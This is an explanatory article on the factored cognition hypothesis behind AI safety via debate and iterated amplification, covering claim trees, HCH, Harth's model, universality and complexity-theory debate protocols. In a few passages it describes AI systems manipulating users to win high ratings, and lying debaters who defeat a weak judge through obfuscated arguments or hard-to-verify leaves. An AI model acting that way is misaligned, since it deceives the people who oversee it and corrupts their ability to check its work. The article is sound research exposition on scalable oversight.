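# The factored cognition hypothesis in AI safety via debate

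## Debate, amplification and the limited judge

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over a question, and a less capable judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, hoping that a weak judge could reach sound verdicts on the work of much stronger systems. This hope depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the assumption that the case for a correct answer can be broken into steps small enough for the judge to check. Iterated amplification, a closely related method in which a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to copies of an AI system, relies on the same assumption.

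Research on debate continues. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the aim of debate as setting AI models against each other until the problem is reduced to "a manageable subtask". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) uses debate as the basis for a draft safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

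### Supervising answers that nobody can check

To train a machine-learning system, developers need a way to tell how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs. But a person cannot produce a good economic policy on demand, or tell whether a proposed one is good just by looking at it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and give managing the security of a large computer network as another example.

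Developers could wait for the real outcome, but for a public transit system each data point might take ten years. More often they use a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a system optimises hard for it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

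Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. Harder still are tasks where the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unaided. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so that criticism needs to be checked too, and so on. Debate is the end point of this series, with arguments and objections continuing until the person has enough information to decide.

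### The rules of debate

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

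The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge's verdicts are the training signal. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. Human time is limited, so a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can skip the debate and stop once it gives its answer at step 2.

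The game differs from a courtroom or a school debating competition in several ways. Nobody assigns a debater a side, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. A debater may say that the question is too hard to settle, but must then defend that claim. And a debater who makes several points can lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one of them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up, not when the judge feels sure. A judge who stopped after hearing "Bali" would have forgotten about the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would not have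 known about the expedited service. Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through. Switching would concede the game, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

A debate can therefore be short even when the full case is enormous. All the relevant points and counterpoints about Alaska, Bali and everywhere else form a branching tree, and the debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong and each picks the line most damaging to the other, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. "AI safety via debate" compares this to Go, where a novice who cannot tell whether an opening move was good can still watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

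All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

*AI safety via debate* reports one formal experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one per turn, and chose between the two digits they had named. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images, even though the liar had nine wrong digits to try and needed only one of them to work. In those games, the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without that requirement, the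 honest debater's average fell to 74.4 percent. The result shows that opposed, well-informed debaters can choose evidence that helps a judge who sees very little. It is weaker evidence about arguments in words, because the debaters could not misreport a pixel and the judge had no chain of reasoning to follow.

### Amplification and HCH

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification no opponent appears. A person, H, works with several copies of the current model, X, and the combined team answers questions that neither could answer as well alone. Christiano and colleagues train the model in a loop:

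1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question.
2. X learns to give the team's final answer directly, on seeing only the question.
3. H teams up with copies of the improved X, and the loop starts again.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no help from it and can handle only questions that H can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into easy pieces for X to answer, and X learns to answer the harder question directly. As this repeats, the range of questions widens. H working with X can always answer slightly harder questions than X alone, and X keeps learning from those answers. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

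One of the paper's test problems shows the mechanism. It asks where item x ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items. Someone who can only look up the result of a single shuffle faces a long chain of lookups. But 2k shuffles are k shuffles followed by k more, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). H can therefore ask one copy of X where x lands after k shuffles and another where that item lands after k more, and neither copy needs to know about the longer chain.

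Christiano and colleagues tried five problems of this kind. Their model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, although it never saw those answers for the questions that needed breaking down. Ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples, while amplification queried H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem. However, H was a short program that the researchers had written in place of a human, and every problem had a known method for breaking it down. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

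For those they offer a thought experiment about comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Construction cost splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. At each level somebody has to weigh the replies against each other, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and they hope X will learn those judgements along the way. The split need not be efficient, because the model still has something to learn from if ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one copy alone.

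During training, the tree of subquestions defines what counts as a good answer. The finished model has learned to answer questions without the tree, and it may do so by a quite different and more holistic process.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. In HCH, a person with a question and a little time can put subquestions to perfect copies of themselves. Each copy also has a little time and can put subquestions to further copies, without end. Nobody could run HCH, since the number of people multiplies at every level, but it is useful as a target. If every round of amplification went perfectly, the trained model would give the answers that this tree of people would give. Researchers can therefore ask whether the tree's answers would be any good without considering the difficulties of machine learning.

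### Ought and the fifteen-minute question

The term "factored cognition" comes from a project at Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to the new organisation in May 2018, alongside a separate grant from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the papers on both debate and amplification (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). Ought (2018) dates its first technical write-up on factored cognition to March 2018.

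Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, opens with a thought experiment about the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. They could look things up, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but someone who had never studied physics could not learn enough in that time to say much about how supersymmetry breaks in a field theory. The person can then delegate up to 100 tasks to equally able and motivated copies of themselves, who each get 15 minutes to work but whose replies arrive instantly. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. It adds up to 25 hours of thinking. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and each further layer multiplies the total by 100.

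Total thinking time therefore quickly stops being scarce, but each individual still spends at most 15 minutes on the problem and sees only a limited part of it. Ought asks what such an arrangement could do and "what tasks would stay out of reach, if any". It calls this approach factored cognition, which means solving difficult problems by combining small and mostly context-free contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture".

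Ought had a practical interest in factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* tutorial distinguishes systems that people supervise step by step from those they supervise only by results, and presents factored cognition as a precondition for the step-by-step kind. By July 2018, Ought had built two prototype tools for recursive question-answering and had tried one of them only informally, with one user at a time. It later ran experiments with groups of participants. *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, April 2022) describes Ought as an applied machine learning lab and discusses its work on a product, Elicit.

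### Claim trees, leaves and self-contained steps

A claim tree is an argument laid out as a main claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on down. Suppose a family is deciding when to leave the house:

- The family will catch the 6:10 train if it leaves home at 5:30.
  - It will reach the station by 5:55.
    - The bus stop is three minutes' walk from the house.
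    - A bus leaves that stop at 5:35 and reaches the station at 5:55.
  - It needs less than 15 minutes to get from the bus to the train.
    - The walk to the platform takes five minutes.
    - The family already has its tickets.

The four statements at the bottom are the leaves. The judge has to assess a leaf without breaking it down further, and also has to check whether each group of subclaims is enough to establish the claim above it.

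A step is self-contained if somebody can do it or check it without knowing the larger task. The leaf about the bus is self-contained once it names the stop and the day, because a stranger with a timetable can then check it without knowing about the train. The leaf about the walk to the platform is not quite self-contained. Five minutes may be enough for most people but too short for this family, whose grandmother walks with a stick, so a stranger can check the claim only if it mentions her.

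Amplification works down a tree like this from the top, giving each question to a different copy of the model, then collects the answers on the way back up. A debate follows a single branch. If Bob thinks the family will miss the train, he disputes the 5:55 arrival, then the bus, and then shows the judge the Sunday timetable, which lists no 5:35 bus. The judge reads one line of the timetable and does not need to look at the rest of the tree.

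Either way, a person ends up judging something small. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to a context where a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". This requires that the reasoning behind a correct answer to a hard question can be broken into many small steps. A person with little time who sees little of the whole must be able to handle each step, and getting the steps right must be enough to get the answer right.

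## What the factored cognition hypothesis claims

How much this requirement demands depends on who does the breaking down. In a debate the debaters do it, and they may know the answer before they start. In amplification a person with little time does it while still looking for the answer. Rafael Harth's sequence *Factored Cognition*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, therefore gives the hypothesis in two versions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reduced each to about a sentence in a summary of the series:

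- For debate, every question has a claim tree for its correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf.
- For HCH, the tree of people returns the correct answer to every question.

Harth thinks it makes no sense to speak of one factored cognition hypothesis for both debate and HCH. The debate version requires only that a good tree exist, while the HCH version requires a group of people to produce the answer. Harth ties both versions to a particular person and set of questions, so the hypothesis could hold for one judge on questions of contract law and fail for the same judge on economic policy. The HCH version also depends on how long each person has and what kinds of message they may send.

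### Harth's model of debate

Harth simplifies the game to what he calls Ideal Debate. One debater gives an answer and an explanation, which is a list of statements that together establish the answer. The opponent points at one statement in the list. The first debater either explains that statement with a further list or ends the debate, and must eventually end it. The judge then tries to verify the last statement the opponent pointed at. The first debater wins if the judge can verify it. Otherwise the opponent wins, even if the judge is 80 percent confident that the statement is true.

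The opponent in this game never offers an answer or an argument. Harth strongly suspects that running the game literally would be disastrous, because a clever first debater could break out of the format and manipulate the judge, and the opponent would have no way to point this out. He uses the game as an idealisation of debate, as HCH is an idealisation of amplification.

Every explanation includes an implication, the statement that the rest of the list is enough to establish the claim. In the train example, it links the two main subclaims to the claim that the family will catch the 6:10. The opponent can point at the implication like any other statement, and the first debater then has to explain why it holds. Harth sees no sharp line between facts and inferences. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it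 is, strictly speaking, entirely about implications, even though the steps feel like ordinary facts.

He then assigns every statement a difficulty. For a given human h, the set Sₕ contains everything that h would count as a statement, and dₕ(s) is a positive number that measures how hard it is for h to verify the statement s. Verifying a statement can be much harder than understanding it. Most people immediately understand the claim that any finite set of primes leaves out at least one prime, but verifying it takes a proof. Length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a short line such as "y = a·b" may depend on definitions from much earlier in the debate. The units are arbitrary, so Harth sets the difficulty of the hardest statement that h can verify to 1.

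With these pieces the debate version becomes a formula. For every question in the set,

min over T of ( max over P of dₕ(P) ) ≤ 1

Here T is a claim tree for the correct answer, P is a path from the top of T to a final statement, and dₕ(P) is the difficulty of that final statement. The first debater chooses the tree to make the final statement easy, and the opponent chooses the path to make it hard. Only the hardest path matters, so a tree is no use to the honest debater if it has one final statement that the judge cannot verify, even if a thousand others are easy.

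Harth also describes, without mentioning the debaters, which answers Ideal Debate can reach. Let D₀ be the statements that the judge can verify directly. D₁ adds every statement that has an explanation using only statements in D₀, D₂ adds those with an explanation using only statements in D₁, and so on. If the judge can verify the timetable, the length of the walk and the relevant implications, the statement that the family arrives at 5:55 is in D₁ and the statement that it catches the train is in D₂. Harth proves that the debate version holds exactly when every correct answer is in some Dₙ. The proof builds a tree for each new statement by joining the trees for the statements that explain it.

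The result assumes that both debaters are as strong as possible. A weaker first debater may miss the best explanation, so some answers can no longer win, while a weaker opponent may fail to point at the hardest statement, so more answers can win. Harth does not know whether these effects cancel when the debaters are equally weak.

Harth found no comparable formula for HCH. In Ideal Debate the human acts only at the end, but in HCH the human chooses subquestions throughout, so a faithful model would have to describe how that person thinks. Harth compares an honest debater to a professor who knows a proof and picks the clearest way to present it, and a person in HCH to a student who still has to find the proof. The two might break down 987 × 123 identically, but they probably would not break down the proof that there are infinitely many primes in the same way. The professor knows to ask whether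 any finite set of primes can yield a new one, a question many students would never think of. It can, because multiplying all the primes in the set and adding one gives a number that none of them divides.

One of Harth's exercises shows how large this gap can become. Suppose an answer has 10,000 possible explanations, only one is simple enough to use, and a person has time to try 100 at random. The person finds the good one 1 percent of the time, while an ideal debater always picks it immediately. HCH would be almost the same as Ideal Debate if it had an oracle that supplied the right subquestions at every point.

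### The last step happens inside one person

The debaters eventually have to stop splitting an argument, and the judge must then verify a statement without any further splitting. If another split would have helped, the first debater would have made it. The corresponding step in HCH is when a person has to turn the replies to their subquestions into an answer. Harth points out that both steps take place entirely inside the human, and that the correctness of either scheme ultimately depends on whether the human judges an explanation correctly.

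He suggests looking at how the difficulty of this last step grows. A person who gets perfect answers to any question slightly easier than the one in front of them still has some work to do, and that work may or may not get harder as the questions do. If its difficulty levels off within the person's abilities, delegation can carry on to harder and harder questions. Perfect help eventually stops being enough if the difficulty keeps rising. For debate, this means tracking how the difficulty of the final statement changes as the original answer becomes more complex.

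In some mathematical proofs, the last step of the decomposition stays easy to judge. Harth's example is a linear algebra exercise, proving that for any linear map T on seven-dimensional real space, no power of T² + T + I equals zero. He splits the proof into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can verify with school algebra, without knowing what a linear map is. Another requires the judge to look up a theorem but not to understand why it is true. Only two require someone to explain concepts from linear algebra.

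### Four claims under one name

Discussions of factored cognition often run four claims together:

- Existence: the correct answer has a claim tree that the judge could check, including every leaf and every implication.
- Discovery: somebody can find that tree.
- No convincing rival: a false answer has no tree that the judge would find equally convincing.
- Composition: correct judgements of the parts add up to a correct judgement of the whole.

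Debate and amplification rely on them differently.

| Claim | Debate | HCH and iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Needed | Needed |
| Discovery | The debaters have to find the tree | Each person has to find the next subquestions |
| No convincing rival | Needed against a debater who lies | Needed against honest mistakes |
| Composition | The judge has to recognise when the parts are enough | Each person has to combine the replies correctly |

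Shah draws a similar line in a comment on the alignment researcher Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. His weak hypothesis covers existence and composition, and adds that the human never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. If that holds for leaves as well, it also rules out convincing trees for false answers. His strong hypothesis requires that a human can either answer each question directly or find subquestions and combine their answers correctly. HCH needs the strong hypothesis, and so does iterated amplification, because its training signal comes from people doing this work. Debate needs only the weak hypothesis, but the AI debaters must be powerful enough to find the tree so that people don't have to.

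If people could try every possible way of splitting a question, they would find a good one whenever one existed. Harth excludes this kind of brute force because a trained model can imitate an enormous tree of people only if some method gets the same results with less computation, and he assumes that no such method exists for blind search. Shah is not convinced. If each person consults two others, a tree 99 levels deep contains about 10³⁰ people, and with perfect training a model could imitate it after 99 rounds of amplification. Shah expects imperfect training to multiply the number of rounds by a modest factor, perhaps 100, but this factor is a guess, and the number could be much higher if errors built up from round to round. He does not expect reasoning on such a scale to look like anything an individual does. Harth leans against the HCH version of the hypothesis, largely because he doubts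 that people in HCH would find good subquestions, and is cautiously optimistic about debate.

The debate version of the hypothesis in Harth's sequence doesn't cover false answers. If it holds, an honest debater can always win, but a dishonest one might be able to win too. Harth addresses lying in a separate argument. Any explanation of a false answer must contain at least one false statement, because if every statement were true, including the claim that the others imply the answer, the answer would be true too. The opponent points to the false statement, and any explanation of that statement must also contain a false one. This repeats until the debate ends on a false statement, and the liar wins only if the judge mistakes it for an obvious truth. The argument assumes that the opponent can always tell which statement is false, which isn't the case for obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither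 debater can find.

Demski tries to justify debate without relying on claim trees. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows a human what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. In his game, a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive defeater and loses two when the opponent produces one. A debater caught in a lie is then better off conceding than lying again. If this works, debate could protect a judge from manipulation even on questions where no complete claim tree exists, although it might not reach every answer that HCH could. Demski acknowledges that the game may have many stable outcomes, some of them dishonest. After an exchange with Shah, he also conceded that he had given little argument for preferring his scoring rule to the usual zero-sum one.

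### Counting 1,024 reports

Suppose that 1,024 households have tried a new electric heater. Each has sent in a report with a tick in a box marked "positive" or "negative". A debater claims that 700 of the reports are positive, when the true number is 690. To defend the claim, the debater splits the reports into two halves and gives a number for each. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 700, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. The debater then splits that half, and they continue in the same way. One possible debate looks like this:

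| Split | Reports in each half | Sum the judge checks | Claim for the disputed half | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 352 + 348 = 700 | 348 | 338 |
| 2 | 256 | 170 + 178 = 348 | 178 | 173 |
| 3 | 128 | 90 + 88 = 178 | 90 | 87 |
| 4 | 64 | 46 + 44 = 90 | 46 | 44 |
| 5 | 32 | 23 + 23 = 46 | 23 | 22 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 + 11 = 23 | 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 | 3 |
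| 9 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the total is false, the number for at least one half must also be false, because two true numbers would add up to the true total. At each split, the opponent picks a half with a false number. After ten splits, the judge has checked ten sums and has one report left to read. The debater says it is positive, the judge finds a tick in the negative box, and the debater loses. If the total were 700, an honest debater could give true numbers at every split, and the last report would match the claim. Complexity theorists also follow a single disputed branch in their proofs about debate.

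In HCH, nobody proposes a total to test and no opponent points to the error, so people have to read all 1,024 reports. One person reads each report, and another 1,023 people each add two numbers. Nobody does more than a moment's work, but together they do far more than the judge does in the debate. The debate saves the judge this work only because the debaters, which are AI systems, have already read the reports and know the counts.

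All four claims hold for this question. Every sum and every report is easy to check, and any way of halving the pile works. An opponent who knows the counts can always expose a false total, and adding correct counts for the two halves gives the correct total.

Even in this example, human mistakes affect the two methods differently. If people misread 1 percent of the reports, HCH makes about ten errors, some of which may cancel out, and its total is slightly wrong. In a debate, a single positive report that the judge will misread as negative can make the true total lose, because an opponent who knows about the report can steer the debate to it. In Harth's model, that report is a leaf with a difficulty above 1, and one such leaf is enough to make the whole tree unreliable.

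Suppose the question is instead whether the reports are favourable on the whole, and eight households mention a faint burning smell, each in a different batch of 128 reports. Someone who reads a single batch finds mostly satisfied customers and one odd remark, and reasonably calls the batch favourable. All eight batches get the same verdict, so the whole pile looks favourable. Someone who saw the eight remarks together would suspect a fire hazard and might well decide the opposite.

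The first problem is with composition. Each verdict was reasonable given the evidence in its batch, but together they give the wrong answer. The person at the top of HCH could prevent this by asking for a list of complaints from every batch, or for any mention of burning. But they would have to think to ask before knowing that the smell mattered, so the problem with composition becomes a problem with discovery.

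A debater who has read everything can avoid the batches. It might build a tree claiming that eight households report a burning smell, that eight such reports from unrelated homes point to a fault in the heater, and that a fire hazard outweighs the comfort the other households praise. The judge can read eight reports. But the opponent might build a tree claiming that about 700 households were satisfied, that few heaters do so well, and that any large pile of reports contains some strange remarks. Every leaf in that tree may be true. The debaters can go on to argue about how often new heaters smell harmlessly of burning dust, or whether all eight came from the same factory. Eventually the judge has to weigh a possible fire against hundreds of satisfied customers. Arithmetic was enough to combine the parts of the counting question, but combining these parts depends on the judge's sense of proportion.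 If that is poor, the wrong answer may have just as convincing a tree as the right one.

### Universality

Under both versions of the hypothesis, every question in some set gets its correct answer, but neither version specifies what makes an answer correct. In the discussion of his post, Demski gives the example of asking what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato had fish, then "fish" is true, but no argument could establish it. Shah replies that he usually takes the correct answer to be the one people would want from an AI system if they knew everything the system knows. Here that would be "nobody can tell", or perhaps a guess based on the typical Greek diet. On this reading, debate has to reveal what the AI system knows, and the definition of a correct answer depends on what it means for a computation to know something.

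Paul Christiano attempts this in *Towards formalizing universality*. He worries that some kinds of reasoning may work well but be impossible for humans to understand. An AI system that reasoned this way could know things that neither a debate nor a tree of people would reveal. Christiano calls an overseer "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation it oversees. His definition, which he describes as preliminary, has three parts.

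1. Ascribing beliefs. To find out what the overseer believes, one asks it. For the computation C, one may use any reasonable method. A chess program's moves, for example, show what it must believe about the position if it is trying to win. The overseer has to match the beliefs that any such method turns up.
2. Comparing beliefs. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the computation's, and 𝔼 for those of somebody evaluating them both. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs, 𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ].
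3. Covering all computations. No fixed overseer could outdo every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation, for instance by allowing a longer debate. He writes it as A[C]. It is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

The equation means that an evaluator who knows both beliefs will adopt the overseer's. Suppose a program estimates a 70 percent chance that the heater will be recalled, while a debate arrives at 20 percent. If the debate dominates the program, an evaluator who hears both figures will also estimate 20 percent, because the debate's estimate already takes into account any good reason behind the program's. Christiano does not require the overseer to be closer to the truth on every question. That would be impossible, since even a person who learns a true fact will move further from the truth on some questions.

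Whether a system counts as universal depends on who evaluates it. A debate with Alice as judge cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. This is a particular problem for factored cognition because people have some knowledge and know-how that they can use only when they see a lot of material at once. If HCH restricts them to short messages, it loses that knowledge, and someone who has it can no longer regard HCH as universal. Lifting the restriction would not solve the problem, because Christiano expects people to behave badly when given arbitrary complex inputs. He wants a range of inputs small enough for people to handle sensibly and rich enough to preserve universality, but he does not show that one exists.

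Christiano worries most about computations that "just work". For example, a search might try a vast number of programs and keep one that has predicted past recalls well. Its record is a reason to trust it even if nobody can explain its success. Christiano works through a mathematical example in which an explanation does exist. Finding that explanation could be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow might be far longer than the program. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument for it. If so, a debate that could use only claim trees about why the program works could not establish everything the program can predict. Christiano hopes that an overseer could instead learn from the program's record how its internal quantities correspond to facts about the world, though he calls this part of his discussion "pretty speculative".

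## Where debate's guarantees assume decomposition

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues gave the first result in 2018, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a more realistic one in 2023. In both results, the question is already broken down into steps that the judge can check.

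### Why a weak judge can settle hard formal problems

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000 but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so H cannot try 2ⁿ possibilities. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

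What H can settle depends on how long the debaters may talk. Suppose a university asks whether it can schedule its exams without clashes. Searching through all the possible timetables could take H far too long, but if Alice proposes one, H can quickly check it. Problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way make up the class NP. Now suppose the university wants a timetable, with a list of backup rooms, that would survive a flood in half of its rooms, whichever half that is. H cannot try every possible flood. But Bob can name the flood that would do the most damage to Alice's timetable, and H needs to check only that one. Alice wins if she has a timetable x that survives any flood y. Irving and colleagues write this as

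∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

Each additional turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets H settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a deterministic physics simulation for an exponential number of steps.

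In the simulation, Alice claims that a program starting in state s will be in state t after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could check that many steps, so she also has to give the state at the halfway point. Bob says which half is false, and they keep halving, as in the debate over the 1,024 heater reports. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which H can check against the program's rules. A computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so a polynomial number of rounds is always enough.

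All four claims that make up factored cognition hold here, as they did for the heater reports, because of how programs run. Every run has a midpoint, so a tree of checkable steps exists, and debaters with unlimited computing power can find it by running the program. If both halves of a run are correct, the whole is correct, so a false claim about the whole always has at least one false half that the opponent can expose.

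### From a formal problem to a human question

Under the 2018 theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play solves it. The mathematician can therefore pick a judge to suit each problem, but the judge in a real debate is a person, whom nobody can redesign for each new question.

One of the paper's sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with her résumé and links to her past work. This question has no program behind it, so there are no states and no midpoint. We can still write the formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) with a real person as H, and it has a definite value, which is whether Alice would win under perfect play. But the proof does not connect that value to whether Eve deserves an interview. The choice of H guarantees this connection for a formal problem, but for a question like this one, the connection depends on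 the factored cognition hypothesis.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", but take the arguments to show that, at least in theory, the strength of the models and the ability to train them could be the only limits on debate. Zooming in on one disputed consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

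Irving and colleagues are also unsure about steps that involve unfamiliar concepts. A judge who has never heard of a functor, a concept from advanced algebra, can still follow some arguments about functors. For example, if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. The judge only has to see that the words fit together correctly. But people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, and they warn that the theoretical result may not carry over to such "powerful but informal reasoning".

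### Human judgment as an oracle

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, a computation can consult an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The oracle represents human judgment and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. The program, M, is a set of instructions in ordinary language.

Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the published studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. Following the plan in full could take many human judgments, and the debate is meant to reach the same answer with far fewer.

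When a debater consults the oracle, it predicts what a person would say, and it may then lie about the prediction. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person answers, so only the judge's queries count as human effort.

The oracle also explains why the model needs two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted machine can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering the checker's questions. That method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, so it fails when part of the computation is a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the result depends on a thousand oracle answers being correct, a checker facing a single machine has to verify all of them. With a second debater, the judge can rely on the opponent to point out a wrong one.

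Chen and colleagues would still like to do without the opponent, because they doubt that two AI models will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. In one of their methods, the judge checks a random sample of the oracle's answers, which works when a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. They suggest making human judgments robust in this way by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. However, their approach still needs decomposition without a second debater, because they too start from a computation that already specifies which questions go to the oracle and how the answers combine.

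### The protocol and the theorem

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the protocol would have three steps.

1. Alice, who argues that the answer is yes, writes out every step of M, including her prediction of each human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct.

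If M's answer is yes, an honest Alice writes out the correct steps, and Bob has no error to point to. If the answer is no, any transcript that ends in yes must contain an error, and an honest Bob can find it by running M himself. The judge does the same small amount of work whether the transcript has a hundred steps or a million.

This version uses cross-examination, which means that the judge can read selected parts of the transcript and that independent copies of a debater can face separate questioning. Without cross-examination, the debaters fall back on the halving method and the judge reads every midpoint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these bounds:

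| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, consistent human answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, consistent human answers | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, varying human answers | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

T is the number of steps in M, S is the memory it uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The notation O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) does not grow with the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate because both the judge and the honest debater can work efficiently. In the 2018 model, the honest debater might have to search through exponentially many possibilities. Here it does only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, and it still beats a liar with unlimited computing power.

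The protocol in the last row of the table allows for people who disagree. At each step, Alice gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the transcript records a yes or a no, so neither debater can rig the result alone. Bob can stop the debate at any point and challenge Alice's probability. For instance, if she says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study and Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters and checks whether the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this.

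The number K measures how sensitive M is to small errors in these probabilities. Averaging the answers of a large population has a low K, because a few wrong answers barely change the average. Asking whether the number of yes answers is odd has a high K, because a single wrong answer reverses the result. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

Even a constant number of queries can be large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol must detect probability differences of about 1/600, and its formula requires about 20 million human ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a variant of the proof with different constants.

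In a later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work more exactly, by counting the bits the judge has to read, but only for formal problems. They assume that everyone knows the exact mathematical function in question and can therefore write it as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a wrong one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, most of them to learn which gate Bob means.

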